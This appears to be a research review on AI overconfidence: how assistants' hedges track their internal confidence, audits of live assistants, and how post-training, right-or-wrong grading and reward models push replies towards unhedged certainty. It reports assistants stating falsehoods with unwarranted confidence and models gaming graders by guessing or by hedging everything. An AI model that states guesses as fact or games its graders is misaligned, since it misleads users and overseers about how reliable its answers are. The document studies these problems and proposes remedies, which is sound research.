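An assistant's hedges could be informative even if it used them in its own way. If its "fairly certain" always meant 60%, regular users could learn to read it that way, even though most people would take the phrase to mean more. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence on one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions.

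For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were closer together, at 0.08 and 0.12. But its hedges were hard to tell apart, because the average confidence behind them varied by only about 8% of its mean.

Models were better at separating hedged claims from plain statements than at separating one hedge from another. When Liu and Cohan ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's expressions by internal confidence, the rankings for different question sets had an average correlation of 0.86, which fell to 0.39 when they removed plain statements. A user can probably learn more from whether that model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

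How often answers with a given hedge are right varies between sets of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured these rates for seven models on seven question sets, covering subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic. The rates from one set predicted accuracy on new questions from the same set with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On other sets the error rose to 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for confidence percentages the models gave when asked.

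Answers with a given hedge tended to be correct more often when the model was more accurate on the whole question set. This is the same problem as the hard-easy effect in stated confidence. A hedge that accompanies mostly correct answers on easy questions can accompany many more errors on hard ones, so a user who learned its meaning on easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones.

### Confident wording in five languages

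Languages differ in how often their speakers hedge, and models partly reproduce these differences. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half worded as certain and half as uncertain. Native-level speakers then rated how sure GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings classified the Llama answers.

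In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's answers had weak wording such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% had strong wording, which conveys complete or nearly complete certainty, compared with 42% in English. GPT-4o's overconfidence rate, the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, was 11% in English, about 15% in Japanese and German, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model averaged 39% across the five languages and the smaller one 49%. Part of the gap between languages comes from differences in accuracy, since GPT-4o got 81% of the questions right in English and 76% in Mandarin.

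The researchers also asked bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English, whether they would rely on an answer after seeing only its opening words. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they read hedges partly as politeness.

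Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer, which for GPT-4o is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures cover only strongly worded answers, which were much rarer in Japanese, so Japanese speakers don't necessarily face a higher risk over a whole conversation. That overall risk also depends on how often each kind of wording appears and how often the hedged answers are wrong. The models were also following sample answers full of hedges and boosters, whereas their ordinary replies are mostly plain statements.

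### Confident failures in real conversations

Logs of real conversations don't rely on artificial prompts, but they don't include correct answers to check the assistant's answers against. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from people who got free access in return for sharing them. One failure they looked for is the "confidence trap", in which the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user doesn't challenge it.

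Three language models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" and "false confidence". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the exchange had failed and how. It marked 62,557 conversations as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of having noticed a problem.

Users visibly reacted to the problem in 7,632 of the failures. The three most common types of unnoticed failure, including the confidence trap, each occurred more often than that. The confidence trap therefore affected more than 7.6% of all the conversations and more than 12% of the failed ones.

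The count of confidence traps is less reliable than the agreement figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on which conversations were traps when both read the same list of tags, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). When they judged from the conversations alone, kappa fell to 0.51. For the underlying tags, it was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, so the models often disagreed about whether an answer was wrong or overconfident.

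Users also may not have accepted the answers they didn't complain about. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and may simply have left. The sample also can't show how often ChatGPT abstained, because Potts and Sudhof removed conversations that began with a refusal and went no further.

The logs date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. To see whether the pattern still held, the researchers had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message conversations: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still of the unnoticed kind, and the confidence trap was still among the three most common types. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it could miss errors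 it would make itself.

### Audits of live assistants

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated replies from the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 replies to 30 questions about the news, collected in May and June 2025. At least one significant problem of any kind appeared in 45% of the replies, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

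The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC round. The journalists rated replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact, but not on how sure they sounded, so the ratings can't show how many of the inaccurate replies were hedged. The BBC/EBU toolkit published alongside the study does list an over-confident tone as a fault, along with refusing to answer a legitimate news question.

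The *Columbia Journalism Review* test of March 2025 recorded both errors and wording. ChatGPT hedged in 7.5% of all its responses, and 67% of its responses were wrong. At least 89% of the wrong answers therefore had no hedge, because even if all the hedged responses were wrong, they would make up only about 11% of the errors (7.5 ÷ 67).

Newer assistants make fewer mistakes about the news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The best chatbots correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions about events reported hours earlier. Their accuracy dropped by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words, which is how people normally use them.

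The rates from live assistants and real conversations have different denominators, so they can't be averaged or ranked.

| Source | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| *Columbia Journalism Review* | 67% wrong, 7.5% hedged, 0% declined | ChatGPT's responses about excerpts from news articles |
| BBC/EBU | 20% with a significant accuracy problem | 2,709 rated replies to 30 news questions |
| BBC/EBU | 0.5% refused | 3,113 questions, including ones each broadcaster added |
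| Potts and Sudhof | Over 7.6% with an unchallenged confident error | 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023–24 |
| Potts and Sudhof | Under 10% failed in any way | 2,000 old prompts answered by each newer model |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Over 90% right, for the best chatbots | Multiple-choice questions on same-day news |

These figures don't establish an overall rate of overconfidence for deployed assistants. The audits cover news, and their results depend heavily on the questions. In the BBC/EBU study, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of replies about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. WildChat covers many more subjects, but its users chose to share their logs, and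 the models they used are out of date.

Measuring how often assistants are overconfident in everyday use would require a random sample of current conversations, a reliable check of each factual claim and a rating of how confident each claim sounded. AI companies are best placed to measure this because they have the conversation logs. An error rate alone would not be enough, because it would count a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" the same as one stated as fact.

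## How training makes answers sound certain

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a model to predict the next word. The resulting base model can continue a document but doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, people's comparisons of replies, and problems whose answers a program can check. This later training is called post-training or, more loosely, instruction tuning.

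Base models tend to be well calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason. Pretraining scores a model on the probability it assigns to real text. If the model consistently gave too much probability to some group of statements, lowering that probability would improve the score, so training tends to remove the error. The paper also reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. In these plots, the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning (which makes rewarded outputs more likely) and less well calibrated afterward.

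A calibrated base model still makes things up. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors will probably be plain statements, because most documents give a birthday without a hedge. Post-training could teach the model to hedge or abstain in such cases, but parts of it reward answering without a hedge.

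### Grading that rewards guesses

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If an assistant has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1-p).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With *k* = 0, the threshold is zero, so even an assistant that is 5% sure gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. With *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%, and an assistant that is 55% sure loses 0.80 points on average by answering (0.55 − 3 × 0.45). AA-Omniscience uses *k* = 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

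Most influential tests score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" can score below an answer containing falsehoods. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so their choices favour guessing.

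Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how judging models by accuracy alone can make a useful safeguard look harmful. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions and added a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

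The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Benchmarks influence training only indirectly. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But developers also train models on right-or-wrong grades. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

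Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used this method to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. No human judged the replies during this stage. On competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between answers. Overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bands where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

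The reward is highest when the model gives all its probability to correct solutions. If a model achieves this, near-certainty is justified on the training problems, but the model can remain nearly certain on new problems while making many more mistakes.

Right-or-wrong grading is a better explanation for why assistants rarely decline to answer than for why they rarely hedge. A grader that checks only the answer gives full marks to both "Port Vila" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila", so it encourages guessing without discouraging expressions of doubt.

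### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Users interact with a tuned model through a chat template, a text layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of this layout from that of tuning. They tested six open models in three forms: the base model, the tuned model with an ordinary text prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities each model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

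| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7, for a total of 15.8. Tuning also improved accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template by 1.1. The increase in calibration error varied widely between models, and the larger model in each family ended up better calibrated.

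A second experiment tested directly for overconfidence. The researchers showed the tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 16 points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

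The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, since only one could be right. Depending on the method, the total averaged 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn and 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-5.2, where the difference ranged from 8 to 22 points. This bias may also help explain Claude Sonnet 4's extreme overconfidence in the HaluEval answers that Michael and colleagues presented as its own.

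The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This is partly reasonable, since a model usually gives the answer it rates most probable. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose the answers and three out of four were wrong, so an answer's presence in the assistant's turn was no evidence that it was right. The bias may therefore be smaller in normal use than it was with these forced answers.

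Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence rating improved calibration without retraining. But this can't change how the original reply sounds, because the user has already read it.

### Reward models that mark down hedges

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, an early study of how reward models contribute to overconfidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after training on preferences. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before this training and clustered near the top afterwards.

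The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of identical replies. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply.

Newer reward models also give lower scores to hedged wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top scorer on a standard reward-model benchmark. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", keeping the answer the same. They argue that a good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last.

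All five generally favoured the plain version even when the answer was wrong. The middle column below shows their choices on general-knowledge questions. The last column shows how much less often they picked a right answer over a plain wrong one when the right answer was hedged, averaged over four question sets.

| Reward model | Chose the hedged version of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
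|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 37.6% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 27.1 points |

The average loss was 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, chose a hedged right answer over an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. The one exception to the overall pattern came on a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where the AllenAI model chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time.

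These results don't show that people penalize hedges as strongly as the reward models do. A reward model could have learned that hedged replies are usually worse in other ways, such as being vague or wrong, and then applied this to replies that differ only in the hedge. Some preference data also comes from AI systems instead of people. And if raters choose the unhedged version only 60% of the time, a reward model can learn that slight preference and give the unhedged version a slightly higher score nearly every time.

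Developers sometimes penalise hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method for image-captioning models that includes a penalty to stop them from gaming the judge by hedging everything. Each caption has a free allowance of hedges that grows with its length. Each hedge beyond that multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61%. Such a penalty discourages empty caution, but it can also discourage a justified hedge once the allowance is used up.

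### How a slight preference can remove most hedges

Training can turn a small preference among raters into a large change in an assistant's wording. Suppose raters compare two replies that are equally correct and differ only in a hedge, and they choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. This figure is invented. Let $r_u$ and $r_h$ be the reward scores of the unhedged and hedged replies. The standard training method for reward models, which Leng and colleagues also describe, treats the difference between the scores as a prediction of the raters' choice:

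$$\Pr(\text{unhedged chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_u-r_h)}}.$$

Setting this to 0.6 gives

$$r_u-r_h = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405.$$

Developers then train the assistant to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The standard penalty is a coefficient *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a reply *y* and $r(y)$ is its reward, the best new probability is proportional to

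$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing this expression for the unhedged reply by the same expression for the hedged one shows that training multiplies the odds of unhedged wording by

$$e^{(r_u-r_h)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With *β* = 0.1 this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The effect on the share of unhedged replies depends on where the model started.

| Unhedged before training | After, with *β* = 1 | After, with *β* = 0.1 |
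|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

If the model starts at 50% and *β* is 1, it matches the raters' 60%. With a lower *β*, and so a weaker penalty, it rises far above 60%, because training pushes it towards whichever reply scores higher rather than towards the raters' mix of choices.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 60% preference exactly and applies it to every question. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty, and that nothing else in the reward depends on hedging. Stopping training early would make the change smaller, and a stronger bias in the reward model would make it larger. If raters spotted wrong answers and preferred hedged versions of them, training would increase hedging on those answers by the same calculation, provided the model could identify which of its answers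 were likely to be wrong.

### Training that reverses the effect

The simplest remedy is to penalize wrong answers during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models barely responded to penalties stated in a prompt, so it built the penalties into training, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen penalty for a wrong one. Different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. A model trained to adapt to any penalty did worse than models trained for one penalty each, so a developer would have to decide before training how serious a mistake is.

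Other methods train the model to state an accurate probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, which rewards correctness and calibration together. The model gives a confidence *q* with its answer and earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the squared gap between *q* and the outcome. With a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr].$$

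This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true chance that the answer is right.

Ma and colleagues found that combined rewards of this kind improved calibration but reduced accuracy. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that make it more accurate also tend to make it more confident, so the two goals conflict. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the working and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence statement. It also uses the share of correct answers among several attempts as a steadier target for confidence. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy was as high as under correctness-only training.

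Later work tries other sources of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with an output that training can adjust directly. On mathematics and code, it reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared.

Developers can also correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues retrained one to favour high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. Compared with standard training, using it to train Llama 3 8B lowered ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that people chose the better reply. If raters chose a confidently wrong reply, the method would reward confidence in that mistake.

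Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it without retraining the model. This cut the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to about zero, and average performance on a general reward-model benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, so the effect on an assistant's wording is unknown.

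*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to fix wording. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The method first teaches a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then rewards it when these scores match its internal confidence, measured by repeated sampling. It also gives smaller rewards for correctness, calibration and format.

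The model must also predict how well its scores match. Let $F_{\text{actual}}$ be the share of sentences whose scores are close enough to internal confidence, and $F_{\text{predicted}}$ the model's own estimate of that share. The accuracy of its self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

If a reply's scores match better than average, training multiplies that part of its learning signal by 1 + *Z*. For example, if four of five sentences match, the actual share is 0.8. A prediction of 0.8 then gives a multiplier of 2, while a prediction of 0 gives only 1.36. Replies that match well and come with an accurate prediction of the share therefore influence the model most.

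In a separate final step, a second language model rewrites the reply, turning the scores into hedges that suit the context. The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten question sets, including mathematics and science. They measured faithfulness with a revised version of *MetaFaith*. The figures below are from before the rewriting step. The Brier score compares internal confidence with accuracy.

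| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, same rewards without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, same rewards without self-assessment | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, with self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

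After rewriting, faithfulness was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of three commercial models, scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve its hedging. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from an earlier training method at least 95% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The judges compared two ways of hedging, so this doesn't show that people would choose a hedged reply over an unhedged one.

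The method requires an extra round of training before the reinforcement learning, many sampled answers per question, and a second model to rewrite each reply. The largest model that Liu and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial assistant has. On Llama, adding self-assessment to the training improved faithfulness but worsened the Brier score.

### Human taste compared with grading and format

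Overconfidence can grow without any human preference for confident replies. Ma and colleagues increased it by rewarding correct answers alone, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues increased it by changing whose turn an answer appeared in. In their comparison of base and tuned models, tuning accounted for 83% of the rise in expected calibration error (13.1 of 15.8 points). This can't all be attributed to human preferences, because tuning can combine sample conversations, preference training and right-or-wrong rewards.

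There is also good evidence that reward models contribute to overconfidence. Leng and colleagues ran the same training with an ordinary reward model and with one corrected for its bias toward confident answers. The corrected model produced better-calibrated assistants, so the bias was a cause of the overconfidence. The bias may have come from raters' taste, but it could also reflect a real link between hedging and poor answers in the training data.

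The mix of causes probably differs between the ways an assistant conveys certainty. Right-or-wrong grading best explains why it tends not to abstain. Reward models best explain missing hedges, because these models score the wording itself. Inflated confidence ratings have at least three likely sources: reward models, correctness-only training and the chat format.

None of these studies measures how much of the overconfidence comes from human raters' preferences. To estimate this, researchers could train copies of one base model on human comparisons, removing the raters' preference for unhedged replies from the data for half the copies. They would also penalize some copies in each half for wrong answers. Differences in how often the resulting assistants hedged would show how much each factor mattered. For commercial assistants, only the developers have the data and reward models to run this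 test.

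## Whether people choose confident answers when comparing replies

Human ratings can push assistants towards confident wording only if raters tend to prefer it. Much of the direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes don't record the reasons for each choice, so researchers have to work out what the winning replies have in common.

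### What wins votes on Chatbot Arena

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare pairs of replies from 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024 on 40 traits. For the trait "makes more confident statements", the model picked reply A, reply B, both or neither. The researchers compared these picks with people's votes.

Their main measure, strength, multiplies two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one reply over the other. The other number is kappa, here for the agreement between its picks and the votes. If voters chose the reply with more of a trait in a share *p* of the relevant pairs, leaving out ties, then

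$$\kappa = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}.$$

For confident statements, relevance was 0.43 and kappa was 0.23, which gives a strength of 0.10. Solving for *p* shows that voters chose the more confident reply about 62% of the time. The last column below shows the other kappas converted the same way.

| The reply... | Relevance | Kappa | Strength | Share of votes won |
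|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 62% |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 58% |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 68% |
| makes more confident statements | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 62% |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 41% |
| refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 | 13% |

Formatting has a higher strength than confidence mainly because replies differ in formatting more often. When replies differ in confidence, the more confident one wins about as often as the better formatted one does when they differ in formatting. Admitting uncertainty and refusing to answer have the same strength because refusals nearly always lose but are rare, while replies that admit uncertainty lose only 59% of the time but are more common.

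The researchers repeated the analysis on two other collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and PRISM. Confident statements again had a positive strength, at 0.06 on MultiPref and 0.10 on PRISM. Acknowledging limits had almost no effect (0.01 and −0.01), so the penalty found on Chatbot Arena may not apply elsewhere.

Confidence is also one of the harder traits to label. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, they barely agreed beyond chance on whether the trait applied to a pair (a kappa of 0.10). When both thought it did, they picked the same reply 67% of the time. The measured effect also depends on which AI model does the labelling. When GPT-4o mini labelled 1,000 MultiPref pairs judged by human experts, the strength of confident statements was 0.21. These labelling problems leave the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

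### Why assertive replies can look better

People might prefer confident replies because they notice fewer mistakes in them. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by varying how assertive five models sounded when they summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and unsure. One group of raters scored the replies' quality, another marked errors, and a third judged assertiveness.

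The researchers also checked some of the replies for errors themselves. The table shows the share with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors found by raters | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked errors in three times as many cautious replies as assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in only half as many cautious replies as assertive ones. The raters had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 replies of each kind and knew what they were testing. Even allowing for this, raters missed most of the errors in assertive replies.

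Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. This doesn't show that the assertive tone raised the scores, because the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make replies shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. A rater may have marked that reply down because it lacked a sloe gin recipe, rather than because it was cautious.

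An earlier experiment in the same paper compared ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

### Hedges lose, but boosters don't win

Zhou and colleagues distinguished hedges, which express doubt, from boosters, which express confidence, and studied how models use them, how people respond to them and how often raters choose them. They first gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. Under an ordinary prompt, at most about 5% of replies contained a hedge or a booster. Across prompts that asked for reasoning, an expression of certainty or both, 20% of replies contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

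In the trivia task described earlier, players never learned whether the fictional assistant, Marvin, was right. In a second version, three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

In one group, Marvin used confident wording only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. These players chose correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20 rounds. These players chose correctly only 86% of the time in the rounds where Marvin's wording was accurate. A third group saw five right answers with hedges instead, and chose correctly 98% of the time in the later rounds. Misplaced confidence therefore harmed players' later choices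 more than misplaced doubt did, although the groups were small and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players.

Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train a reward model, one of them synthetic, for hedges (expressions of uncertainty) and boosters (expressions of certainty). Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly less common in chosen replies, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain replies 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones.

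These margins are small. The unhedged reply beat the hedged one in about 52% of comparisons if "9%" means a ratio, or about 55% if it means a gap in percentage points. Training can still enlarge such a margin. Under the formula in the earlier worked example, with *β* = 0.1, a model that started with half its replies unhedged would end with 70% unhedged in the first case and 86% in the second.

The three margins are also not fully consistent with each other. If plain replies beat boosted ones by 9% and boosted ones beat hedged ones by 8%, plain replies should beat hedged ones by more than 9%. The comparisons probably involved different questions and replies that differed in more than their hedges and boosters.

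### Disliking hedges and liking certainty

Suppose an assistant answers a question with "It's Nouakchott." Adding "I'm not sure, maybe" would lose it votes whether raters dislike hedges or like certainty. Adding "I'm 100% certain" would gain it votes only if raters like certainty.

If raters only dislike hedges, developers can reduce the penalty for hedging by keeping hedges short, attaching them to the doubtful part of a reply and always giving an answer as well. They can also correct the reward model so that it no longer gives replies lower scores for hedging. Well-supported claims can still be stated plainly, which raters already accept.

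A preference for certainty would be harder to deal with. Raters would prefer a statement with a booster, such as "definitely", to the same statement without one, so training would push assistants to add boosters wherever they could. Developers would need to show raters which answers were right or penalize unwarranted confidence.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence of a mild dislike of hedges but none of a preference for boosters. The results from Findeis and colleagues can't separate the two, because their "more confident" reply could be a boosted reply beside a plain one or a plain reply beside a hedged one. In MultiPref and PRISM, people tended to choose the more confident reply, even though they didn't clearly penalize replies for admitting limits. They may have liked firm wording, or the more confident replies may have been better in other ways.

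If people dislike hedges, that alone is enough to make assistants sound overconfident. Once training removes the hedges, readers rely on the remaining plain statements almost as much as on statements with added words of certainty, such as "definitely".

### What else differs between the replies

Hedged replies often differ from confident ones in ways that would lose votes even without the hedging. They may be vaguer or come close to refusing. They are also less often right. Zhou and colleagues measured 32% accuracy for hedged replies and 53% for confident ones, so a rater who knew the subject could reject many hedged replies because they were wrong.

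In the Chatbot Arena figures, correctness alone could roughly account for the preference for confident replies if confidence and correctness overlapped as much as possible. Gemini rated 30% of pairs as differing in correctness and 43% as differing in confidence, so at most 70% of the pairs that differed in confidence (30 ÷ 43) could also have differed in correctness. If the more confident reply was the more correct one in all of these, and voters cared only about correctness, the confident reply would win 68% of those pairs and half of the rest. Its overall share would be about 62%, which matches its actual share.

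Correctness alone could explain the preference for confident replies only if confidence and correctness overlapped almost completely, which seems unlikely. But the correctness labels are poor. Gemini agreed with human labellers only 64% of the time on which reply was more correct, so correctness may have influenced voters more than the figures suggest. Formatting, length and examples could also explain some of the preference.

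Voters on Chatbot Arena favour longer replies, so the words a hedge adds should help a reply slightly. But in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, caution made replies shorter, which may have hurt them.

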